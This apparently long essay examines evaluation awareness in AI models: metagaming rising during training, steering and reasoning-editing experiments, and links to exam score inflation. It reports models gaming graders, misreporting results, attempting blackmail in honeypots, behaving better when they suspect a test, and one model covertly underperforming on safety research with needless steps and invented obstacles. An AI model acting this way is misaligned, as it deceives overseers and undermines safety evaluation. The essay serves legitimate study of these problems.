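Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for the origin of such suspicions in the training of o3, the model that METR had caught tampering with a timer. OpenAI published their study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, in March 2026. They examined a period of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more capable, before any safety training. None of the tasks tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

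The researchers gave alignment tests to versions of the model saved during training. The share of cases in which the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% at the start to 20.6% by the end. It never mentioned an alignment test during tests of ability, at any stage, so it had not simply learned to call everything an alignment test.

A broader kind of reasoning, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call *metagaming*, increased on both sorts of test. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game. A model is metagaming when it reasons about how it is graded or overseen, beyond what the task says. In one case, the model was told not to use code for its calculations and decided to comply because someone might inspect the record. In another, it was given an impossible programming task and considered whether hidden tests would catch its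 workaround.

A model can metagame without believing that it is being tested, for example by behaving well in real use because a monitor might be watching. It can also metagame on a mistaken belief, as when it correctly identifies an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the grader rewards obedience rather than refusal.

Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the chain of thought stayed about the same length. Incentives also mattered. In a quiz whose instructions said that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent the model's release, mentions of being evaluated increased a lot over training. They did not increase in an otherwise identical quiz where scoring *below* the threshold would prevent release.

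Some metagaming was hard to spot because the model used its own vocabulary. It used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator", apparently for whoever was grading it, and "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything connected with safety tests. The researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts, so an automatic search for words like "test" would have missed some cases.

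Later safety training had mixed effects. On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of cases between the end of this period and the model's release. In the log test it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down.

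Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled programming conversations inside OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Those figures are far below the 4.6% to 23.5% that Hsu and Arnesen found in real use, but they studied different models and deliberately chose situations that resembled a safety test.

Anthropic's models have changed in the same way as OpenAI's. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and in 80% later. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a similar level with a different training procedure. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argues in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the change is therefore unlikely to come from an accident in one company's training tasks.

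### One model, stage by stage

Companies rarely let outsiders see partly trained models, but the developers of OLMo 3 publish versions from every stage of training, along with much of the training data. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave these versions the same 444 harmful requests and counted how often the possibility of a test came up in their chains of thought.

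After the main training stage, in which the model learns to predict text, only about 1.2% of OLMo's answers mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example answers. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that OLMo was copying the examples, which an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, had written. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a possible test in 21% of its answers to a set of safety questions.

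The rate dropped sharply in the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Bharadwaj and Kirk point out that only 8% of the better answers mentioned a test, so the model was now trained mostly on answers that did not. This doesn't fully explain the drop, because DPO pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones, and only 1.6% of the worse ones mentioned a test. If anything, that difference should have made the model mention tests more often.

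The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The rate rose again, by about half on average and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on the most realistic set of requests, which had started with the lowest rate. A comparison of two releases supports this result. The developers made OLMo 3.1 by continuing OLMo 3's reinforcement learning on the same data for about three more weeks, and OLMo 3.1 mentioned tests roughly twice as often as OLMo 3.

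Heidari and colleagues also studied OLMo 3, but with questions from the honesty benchmark.

| Answers with any sign of awareness, after each stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning raised the rate here too. DPO lowered it slightly, and only in the smaller model, so the sharp drop that Bharadwaj and Kirk found may be specific to harmful requests. The probes could already separate tests from real use to some extent in the model that had only learned to predict text. They improved after supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that. If the probes do detect testing, the later stages mainly changed how often OLMo mentioned tests and had less effect on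 whether it could recognise them.

### Why training might have this effect

Models may learn about tests from their training text. The web contains many benchmarks and much discussion of how researchers test AI, and OLMo's example answers show that a model can also pick up the habit of mentioning tests from another model's writing. But learning from text can't easily explain why these mentions kept rising during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from its own attempts.

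Reinforcement learning may reward a model for guessing what the grader wants. Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty because their hidden tests checked for details the tasks didn't state. A model trained on tasks like these would earn more reward if it thought about what those details might be. Training would then make such thoughts more likely, and they could carry over to other kinds of tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming is useful for getting high rewards in general, in which case many training methods would produce it.

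The growth in both o3 and OLMo fits this explanation, but neither study tested it directly. Researchers could do so by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with graders that check only what the task asks for and the other with graders that also check for things the task doesn't mention. If the explanation is right, the second copy should do more metagaming.

Models may also learn to recognise tests as they become more capable. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on four families of open models, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the internal distinction between tests and real use was clearer in larger models. Devbunova's objection applies here too, since larger models may just represent formats more clearly. The higher scores of newer models on Li's benchmark are better evidence,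 because they come from asking the models and not from probes.

General ability doesn't explain everything, however. o3 became more capable throughout the period that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, but it mentioned evaluation more often only in the version of the quiz where a high score would have prevented its release. It could presumably recognise both versions as evaluations equally well, because it was told so in the instructions for each.

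## Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Recognising a test changes what some models do. In most experiments so far, models behaved better when they thought they were being tested, but six OpenAI models did worse on a safety test than in similar real work. Whether a model behaves better or worse seems to depend on what it thinks the test is for.

Models can misbehave less often in runs where they mention a test even if recognising the test has no effect on their behaviour. Suppose a tester runs 100 crude scenarios and 100 realistic ones, and the model mentions a test in 80 of the crude ones and 20 of the realistic ones. It misbehaves in 5% of the crude scenarios, which give it little reason to misbehave, and in 25% of the realistic ones. Within each kind of scenario, the rate is the same whether or not the model has noticed the test. The misbehaviour rate is then 9% among the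 runs that mention a test and 21% among the others. Recognition seems to have more than halved misbehaviour, but the whole difference comes from the mix of scenarios in each group. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same.

### Personality questionnaires

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a standard 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, with each item answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers put between one and 20 items in each prompt and started a new session for each prompt so that the model could not see earlier ones. A personality test is much easier to recognise from 20 questions in a row than from a single question about enjoying parties.

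| GPT-4's average score | One item at a time | Twenty at a time | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

GPT-4 moved towards the more flattering end of all five scales. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. Job applicants, by comparison, score less than half a standard deviation above other people on the traits employers most want.

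Showing a model several questions together can help it recognise a survey, but it also has other effects, such as letting the model make its answers agree with one another. So Salecha and colleagues went back to asking one question at a time and told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey. Its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five questions together, which is good evidence that recognising the survey caused the shift.

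Models that recognised the personality survey more easily tended to change their answers more. Shown five random questions, GPT-4 and Llama 3 identified the survey more than 90% of the time, and their answers moved by about one standard deviation between the one-question and ten-question versions. GPT-3.5 identified it 45% of the time, and its answers moved by 0.48 standard deviations. But Claude 3 also identified it more than 90% of the time, and the answers of the two Claude 3 models moved by only 0.29 and 0.62, so a model can recognise a test reliably and still change its answers relatively little.

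Some of the shift may come from a tendency to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content. When the researchers reworded every item so that agreement counted against the trait, GPT-4's shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations. Paraphrasing the items or changing their order made little difference, so memorisation of the questionnaire alone does not explain the shift.

These models are now about three years old, and the finding matters mostly for how people use such questionnaires. *The Personality Trap* (2026) concludes that there is support for treating personality assessments of language models as valid and reliable, but it also cites several researchers who reject self-reports altogether. GPT-4's answers were highly consistent with one another, but they would also be consistent if they all leaned the same way, so reliability doesn't rule out bias. Asking indirectly is a better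 check. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes work by Ye and colleagues in which models avoided reporting less admired values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but expressed them in response to indirect prompts.

### Editing the chain of thought

Flattering answers to a questionnaire are fairly harmless, but recognising a test might also affect whether a model deceives or how it responds to dangerous requests. To find out, researchers can edit the model's reasoning. They let the model begin its chain of thought, stop it, insert or delete a remark about being tested, and let it continue. The task is the same, so a consistent difference in what the model does next must come from the edit.

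In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model's reasoning often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added such thoughts to the reasoning and more common when they removed them, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

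In 2026, Aranguri and Bloom reported a similar effect on refusals in work from the AI company Goodfire and AISI. According to Bharadwaj and Kirk's summary, newer open models mention testing more often, and this inflates their measured safety. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff also studied open models in 2026 but found little effect. Similarly, AISI has reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 resorted to blackmail about as often when it mentioned a test as when it did not, though this is weaker evidence because it compares unedited runs.

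These results may conflict less than they seem to, because a model's remark that it is being tested can refer to different kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On a set of safety prompts, the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of remark than after the second, depending on how the researchers had steered it. This is what one would expect of a system trying to pass, since it would pass the first test by following instructions and the second by refusing.

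The same researchers then inserted remarks of both kinds into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 insertions moved compliance in the predicted direction. If each had been equally likely to move it either way, a result at least that good would occur about once in 170 attempts. An experiment that pools the two kinds of remark could easily miss these effects. If half of a model's remarks about testing raise compliance by 15 points and the other half lower it by 15, the average effect is zero.

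Another possible explanation is that the model still recognises the test after a sentence is deleted. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never mentioned a test in scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misbehaving. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model has acted as if it recognised a test, with no sign of this in its chain of thought. If a model recognises the test in both the edited and unedited versions without saying so, the edit will seem to have no effect, even if recognition strongly affects the model's behaviour.

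*Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, which examined 32,000 responses from six leading or nearly leading models, fits this second explanation. Whether the prompt looked like a test or like real use predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about tests. The author describes the results as correlational, though, and a prompt that looks like a test may differ in other ways that affect refusals.

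Differences in training could also matter, since a model will learn to act differently in tests only if its training rewarded doing so. Schoen's team studied a model that had gone through extensive reinforcement learning and then training against covert actions. An open model with a different training history might recognise tests just as well without having learned to act on that recognition. Nobody has yet compared these three explanations on the same models.

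### Changing the model's internal state

Steering gets around the problem of unwritten thoughts, because it acts on the activations and not on the text. Suppose that *v* is a direction in the space of activations that points towards tests and away from real use. As the model runs, researchers replace its activations *a* with

*a* + *cv*.

A positive *c* pushes the model's internal state towards "test", and a negative *c* towards "real use". Researchers can also remove the direction by replacing *a* with *a* − (*a*·*v*)*v*, where *v* has length 1. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) instead changes the model's parameters, by adding a probe to them or subtracting it. It found that the effect on compliance with harmful requests varied between models in both direction and size.

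Steering is hard to check on an ordinary model because nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it had really believed it was in use. Hua and colleagues (2025) solved this by training a model to behave differently in tests and in real use, so they knew how it was meant to behave in each. They first trained an open model further on documents describing it as a model that writes type hints during tests but not in real use. Type hints are optional notes in a Python program that specify what kind of data each part expects. The documents also taught the model that a certain cue always meant a test. They then trained it to write type hints in test settings. As intended, the finished model wrote them more often in tests than in ordinary use.

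Steering the model towards real use made it drop the type hints even when the cue was there. Hua and colleagues had derived the steering direction from the original model, before any of this extra training, so it could not have reflected the type-hint habit. This is the clearest demonstration that steering can make a model act during a test as it would elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, since the researchers had planted the habit, and type hints are harmless.

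Anthropic has tried steering on models it was about to release. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test recognition made it mention tests less and misbehave more. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and a discussion in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the results. Suppressing one direction, which Anthropic labelled "Testing vs. Conversation", moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of testing. Other directions and random ones had much less effect, which suggests that the increase did not come merely from disrupting the model.

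With that direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 normally did, but still less than Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is biased towards the other three models, because Anthropic gave their ordinary rates, and suppressing test recognition might have raised those too. The result does show that Opus 4.6 looked somewhat better in the ordinary audit than it would have without whatever that direction represents.

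*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes an experiment in which researchers put a model in a scenario with an opportunity for blackmail. A tool for reading the model's internal state picked up the words "leverage" and "fake" before the model had written anything. The model mentioned a test in 71% of runs and never tried blackmail. After the researchers removed 28 directions linked to test recognition, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and tried blackmail in 13 out of 180.

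The increase from none to 13 is unlikely to be chance, and a tester who saw only the first set of runs would have been wrong to conclude that the model would not blackmail anyone. But the model did not blackmail anyone in the other 167 runs, about 93% of the total. Either it had other reasons for holding back or the steering left some of its suspicion in place, and the drop in spoken suspicion doesn't show which.

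Results were less consistent for OpenAI's o3 and an earlier version of it, which researchers steered with the same sort of paired prompts that Hua's team had used. Steering produced more misaligned actions on some tests and fewer on others, and sometimes misaligned actions disappeared whether the researchers steered towards "test" or "real use". If both directions make the model behave well, steering is probably changing something other than whether the model recognises a test. Anthropic's control, which used random directions, rules out general disruption, but not a direction that mixes testing with something else, such as how formal or artificial the material looks. Devbunova's experiments on format give good reason to worry about such mixing.

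For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, an automated investigator examined the model's internal state in each audit transcript, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, but that the company gave almost no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour. The 43% figure doesn't show whether awareness made the model look much safer, slightly safer or no safer at all.

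Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may notice tests and say so, but it should behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is watching. Counting how often it notices tests does not measure how consistently it behaves.

### Telling the model that it is being tested

The easiest experiment is to add a sentence telling the model that the task is a test and see whether its behaviour changes, which requires no access to the model's internals. Earlier models often ignored this kind of information. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, researchers gave a model late in its reinforcement learning a hint it could exploit, and warned it that people would review its reasoning if it did. The model still exploited the hint in some runs, often after concluding that the warning was a bluff.

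Claude Fable 5.2 reacted much more strongly in a small experiment in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a "honeypot", a task built to give the model a chance to cheat. peralice added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
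|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating by four-fifths but barely changed its predecessor's. peralice says Fable 5.2 is apparently the first model whose cheating depends on being told about a test, but calls the research, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Because running the models is expensive, the experiment tested only one change of wording, the most revealing one from an earlier set of trials. The line is also blunter than anything a model would normally see. The post's original title called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice withdrew that after a comment from Tim Hua, the lead author of the type-hint study.

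The drop can also be read more generously. From the added line, the model can learn both that it is being tested and that the tester cares about its behaviour rather than the highest possible score. An employee who takes shortcuts might stop on hearing that the boss wants the job done properly, and we would not call that deceiving the boss. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding a line that asks for honest work without mentioning a benchmark. *ImpossibleBench* showed that stricter instructions can substantially reduce cheating on short tasks even when they don't mention a test.

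Fable 5.2's behaviour on other tasks makes it harder to accept the generous reading as a full explanation. In a benchmark of honeypots that peralice was helping to build, the model cheated in almost no runs on most environments. Its average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. It described its work so convincingly that peralice at first took the remaining cases for automatic grading errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers its solutions used, by amounts that mattered.

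Peralice then gave Fable 5.2 a task that nobody had built as a trap. The task, from an existing benchmark, TerminalBench, was to speed up a program, and its scoring happened to have weaknesses. Peralice raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of the work outside the part being timed and tailored its program to the test data. From these results, peralice thinks that the model lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the big change is in how it treats recognisable traps.

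Cheating fell sharply on honeypots, with no matching fall on an accidentally flawed task. METR had said that this kind of sudden improvement would worry it. But the comparison includes only one flawed task, and it is unfair because tuning a program to the data it will run on is much less clearly wrong than taking an obvious forbidden shortcut.

### A safety test and real programming work

All of these experiments took place in a laboratory, even when a model was told or steered to believe that it was in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's November 2026 study of whether agents respect warnings compared a test with real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to Infobae, all six models did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

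The Volkswagen case would suggest the opposite, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls the result somewhat surprising. Although these models often reasoned about how they were being graded, any attempt they made to look good went badly.

The most likely reason is that they misjudged what would look good. The models succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall, and in 61.3% of those where the chain of thought showed that a model had correctly guessed the test's purpose. They succeeded in only 22.8% of attempts where they guessed instead that the test was about *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page that an agent will read. The right response to a prompt injection is to ignore the planted text, so a model trying to pass the test will fail if it mistakes a genuine warning for a planted one and ignores it.

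Psychologists would recognise this as a case of demand characteristics in which the participant has guessed the wrong hypothesis. A transcript from OpenAI's research on metagaming shows how a model's reasoning can lead to this behaviour. In a scenario about falsifying a survey, the model wrote that it needed to "replicate whichever orientation will produce 'CORRECT'". A model that thinks like this will behave well on a test if it correctly guesses what the grader rewards, so its score will depend more on how well it guesses than on its values.

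Wrong guesses probably do not explain the whole gap between test and real use. If every attempt had gone as well as those with the correct guess, the overall success rate would have risen by about 15 points, enough to close the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. The guesses were also not randomly assigned. An unusually suspicious-looking warning could lead a model both to think of prompt injection and to ignore the warning, even if the guess itself had no effect. The Qwen3-32B experiment makes a causal reading plausible because researchers edited the model's reasoning to control which purpose it had in mind.

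Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could only roughly match the test cases to the real ones, and that six models is a small sample. A test that is harder than ordinary work would produce lower scores even if models didn't recognise it as a test, as the new ImageNet photographs did. Also as with ImageNet, the models ranked in roughly the same order in both settings. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped somewhat in choosing between models, even though it was a poor guide to how often any one of them would ignore a warning.

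*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* examined whether OpenAI could forecast which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common when it released a new model. For the 13 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of more than 1.5, deliberately challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven, about what chance would give. Replaying real conversations with the new model predicted 12 correctly. Challenging prompts are easier to recognise as tests, but they also differ from what most users ask for, and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed to the result.

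### Scoring low on purpose

A model might also have reason to look weaker than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, because a low score may get it released. Deliberately scoring below one's ability is called *sandbagging*. The purpose is similar to Volkswagen's, although Volkswagen's trick made the car perform better in the laboratory, not worse.

According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and could lower their scores either because a person told them to or by their own choice. The company discusses this in its 2026 Risk Report and describes two possible motives, which could produce identical scores. A model might do badly because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, if the test requires it to deceive somebody,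 or because it wants to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

The report raises this as a risk. The nearest thing to a documented case involves a model's work rather than its behaviour on a test. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did oddly poor work on safety research. It added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. To check, they built a programming test with matched tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. According to the results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the others.

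Telling the model to be careful widened that gap by half. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, says the company has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Williams thinks the simpler explanation is that the model treats these tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. Safety research often involves building deceptive models or looking for ways around safeguards, so the tasks could plausibly look dubious. The effect of the extra instruction fits this explanation, because telling a model to be careful could make it hold back more on tasks it treats as wrong.

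Astra's behaviour depended on the described purpose of the work, and the results do not show that it depended on noticing a test. They do show that a current model can do less than its best without saying so. In most of the sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Researchers found it because the work was noticeably bad and they could then compare it with a matched task. Tests of dangerous abilities usually have no such comparison, because nobody knows in advance how well the model should do. In the system card for the same model, quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

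## Which remedies from exams and inspections work for AI models?

Researchers have proposed several ways to make exams harder to predict, but schools have tried few of them. These ideas are easier to apply to AI models, where they have already exposed inflated benchmark scores. It is harder to stop a model from recognising a test, and the most promising method so far is to replay real conversations, though this misses rare and dangerous situations. Penalising a model for visible signs of misbehaviour can remove those signs without stopping the misbehaviour.

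### Planting unfamiliar questions in an exam

Separate audit tests have drawbacks. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades, does not run every year, and gives pupils little reason to try. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposed putting the audit inside the official exam. Most questions stay as they are, but a few break the patterns teachers have come to expect. If pupils do much worse on those few, their scores are probably inflated.

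Some audit items cover material that the exam usually leaves out, and others present familiar material in an unfamiliar way. For example, one guide to the Massachusetts exam advised pupils to memorise the most common sets of sides for Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5, because the answers are nearly always whole numbers. A question with different side lengths would show which pupils knew the theorem. Koretz gives another example from New York, where four of the five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation asked pupils to pick the largest of four powers of ten. Pupils could usually answer by looking for the biggest exponent, without knowing what an exponent is.

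Changes in presentation affect scores. Koretz and Béguin cite a 2004 study by Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless of mathematics questions from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate schools. People generally did better on near-copies of a question than on questions that needed the same mathematics but looked different.

Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit items appear. An exam board can include them from the first year, using either the same set every time or several sets in rotation. It then knows how hard they are compared with the other questions before coaching starts. But the board can't yet tell which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers have time to get used to the audit items too. If the board waits two or three years, it can study past exams and test-preparation books and aim the audit items at whatever teachers are drilling.

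Inflation is harder to measure if an exam board waits to add audit items, because boards compare years by repeating some questions and treating any improvement on them as learning. Suppose pupils get 60% of the repeated questions right in the first year and 72% in the third, and 8 of those 12 points come from coaching. The board records all 12 points as progress. It then adds audit items, and pupils get 64% of them right. Either the audit items are harder or the 72% is inflated, and the board can't tell which, because no uncoached pupils have answered both sets of questions. But if the gap between the two scores is much wider in some schools than in others, coaching is a likely reason.

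The last two designs are meant to solve this problem. The board can use both early and late audit items, or give the questions to pupils in another state who have not prepared for the exam. The second option is expensive, and the other state's schools gain nothing from it.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, all in mathematics, which tested whether audit items would detect inflation that earlier work had documented. They often did, even though the conditions made inflation hard to detect. The gap between scores on ordinary and audit items was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had just missed the "Proficient" mark the year before. Earlier research had linked both to test preparation. But the researchers found nothing in several comparisons, and they call for more work on how to design the items.

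AI testers have had clearer results from the same idea, with GSM1k's new arithmetic problems and the disguised version of SWE-bench. They can also avoid the exam board's problem by using an old model that never trained on the original test to check whether the new questions are harder, as was done with two models for GSM1k. Koretz worries that schools will accept too few audit items to give a reliable result, but a longer test is less of a burden for a model than for a child.

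### Announcing the questions or keeping them secret

Audit items depend on surprise, but secrecy is not always best. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compares exams to speed traps. If there are only a few police officers and nobody knows where they are, drivers may decide the risk of a fine is too small to matter and speed everywhere. Announcing the officers' positions at least slows traffic on those roads. With more officers or bigger fines, secrecy works better because drivers will then slow down everywhere.

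Suppose a syllabus has 20 topics and the exam covers five. Learning a topic takes a pupil 1 unit of effort, and each tested topic the pupil knows brings a reward worth 2. If the teacher announces the five topics, the pupil learns those five. If the teacher keeps them secret, each topic has a one-in-four chance of appearing and an expected reward of only 0.5, so the pupil learns nothing. If the reward is 5, the expected reward per topic rises to 1.25, and the pupil learns all 20 even though the exam topics are secret. The pupil also learns all 20 for a reward of 2 if each topic takes only 0.4 units of effort. Lazear concludes that tests should be clearly defined for young children and for pupils who find learning hard, and less clearly defined for advanced pupils.

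Leading AI developers are more like the pupil who learns easily, because they benefit greatly from high scores and have the resources to prepare for many tasks. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyzes what an evaluator should reveal to such a developer. In its model, the evaluator knows about only some of the tasks that matter to the public. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to prepare for any others. If it picks a task at random from a secret list, the developer prepares for every task that might be on the list, possibly including some the evaluator has never thought of. For example, a company that has privately found a safety problem may fix it in case the evaluator knows about it too.

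How well this works depends on what the developer expects. Let μ be how much each task matters to the public, and π how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear. Truong and colleagues prove that

loss to the public ≤ 4*B* × TV(μ, π),

where *B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when μ and π agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common. The loss is an average over tasks, so it can never exceed *B* anyway. The guarantee is therefore useful only when TV is below a quarter, which means that the developer's expectations must already be fairly close to what the public needs.

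A score based on one task is also very noisy. Using more tasks makes the score steadier, but it tells the developer more about what the evaluator tends to test. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, out of *N* tasks in all, the limit on the loss becomes

4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*),

even if the developer's expectations matched the public's needs at the start. With 400 tasks and ten revealed each week, this guarantee is worthless after 13 weeks. Revealing one a week makes it last 133 weeks, but with a much less reliable score.

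Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the developer is learning which kinds of task to expect. The evaluator has to keep finding gaps in its coverage, for example from users' reports of failures. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The evaluator began with tasks that used only four of the eight relevant skills. The loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its coverage, but rose and then fell if it corrected part of its coverage in every round. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks work by default. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

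Their evidence comes only from theory and simulation. The developer they model also has a fixed capacity and always uses all of it, so it can't give up like Lazear's discouraged pupil. A small company might give up if it faced a secret test of everything. Secrecy also makes a test's faults harder to find. Engineers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading them, which outsiders can't do with a private benchmark.

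### One test for rewards and another for information

Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that schools should not use the same exam to reward teachers and to track what pupils learn. If a city gave its fifth-graders entirely different exams in 2011 and 2012 and the average rose, nobody could tell whether the pupils were better or the exam was easier. Exam boards therefore reuse questions, often 20% or more of the previous year's paper. A standard handbook advises them to choose questions that form a miniature version of the whole exam. Reusing questions this way makes years easier to compare, but it also makes last year's paper excellent material for coaching.

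Neal would use two exams. One would have no stakes and reuse questions to track learning. The other would determine teachers' rewards and use new questions in varying formats. Its results couldn't show whether this year's pupils knew more than last year's, but they could be used to rank pupils who took the same exam, which Neal considers enough to compare their teachers.

Neal is less worried about coaching for an exam like the GRE than about coaching by teachers who are judged on their students' scores. GRE applicants may learn little of lasting value from coaching, but they go through it only once, and the scores still rank them correctly if strong applicants pick up the tricks as easily as weak ones. Exams used to judge teachers are meant to improve teaching, and coaching for them takes up lesson time every year. A benchmark can be used to rank models or to encourage developers to improve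 them. If all developers prepare for it to a similar extent, customers can still use it to choose a model, but the preparation may do little to make the models more useful.

Koretz doubts that the two exams would stay separate. They would have to cover similar material, since few people would accept judging teachers on one subject and pupils on another, but the more alike they are, the less separating them achieves. Testing time would roughly double. Pupils might not try on an exam that counts only for their teachers, and the exam meant to have no stakes could still put teachers under pressure. Scores in the district in the 1991 study were inflated even though they carried no formal rewards or penalties.

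The equivalent for AI is to keep safety tests out of training. If a developer trains a model until it stops deceiving people in a particular set of scenarios, a perfect score on those scenarios is weak evidence that the model is honest elsewhere. After training against covert actions, o3 took fewer of them, but some of that improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

AI testers need to reuse questions less than schools do, because they can run last year's model on this year's test. But Koretz's other objections still apply. If the training scenarios and the safety tests look alike, the model may learn to pass both without becoming safer in general. A developer can also turn a test into a target without training on it, by comparing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

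### Replaying real conversations

New, secret and separate questions do little to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Unannounced hospital inspections have the same weakness, because staff know about the visit once the inspectors arrive. Researchers avoided this problem with Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

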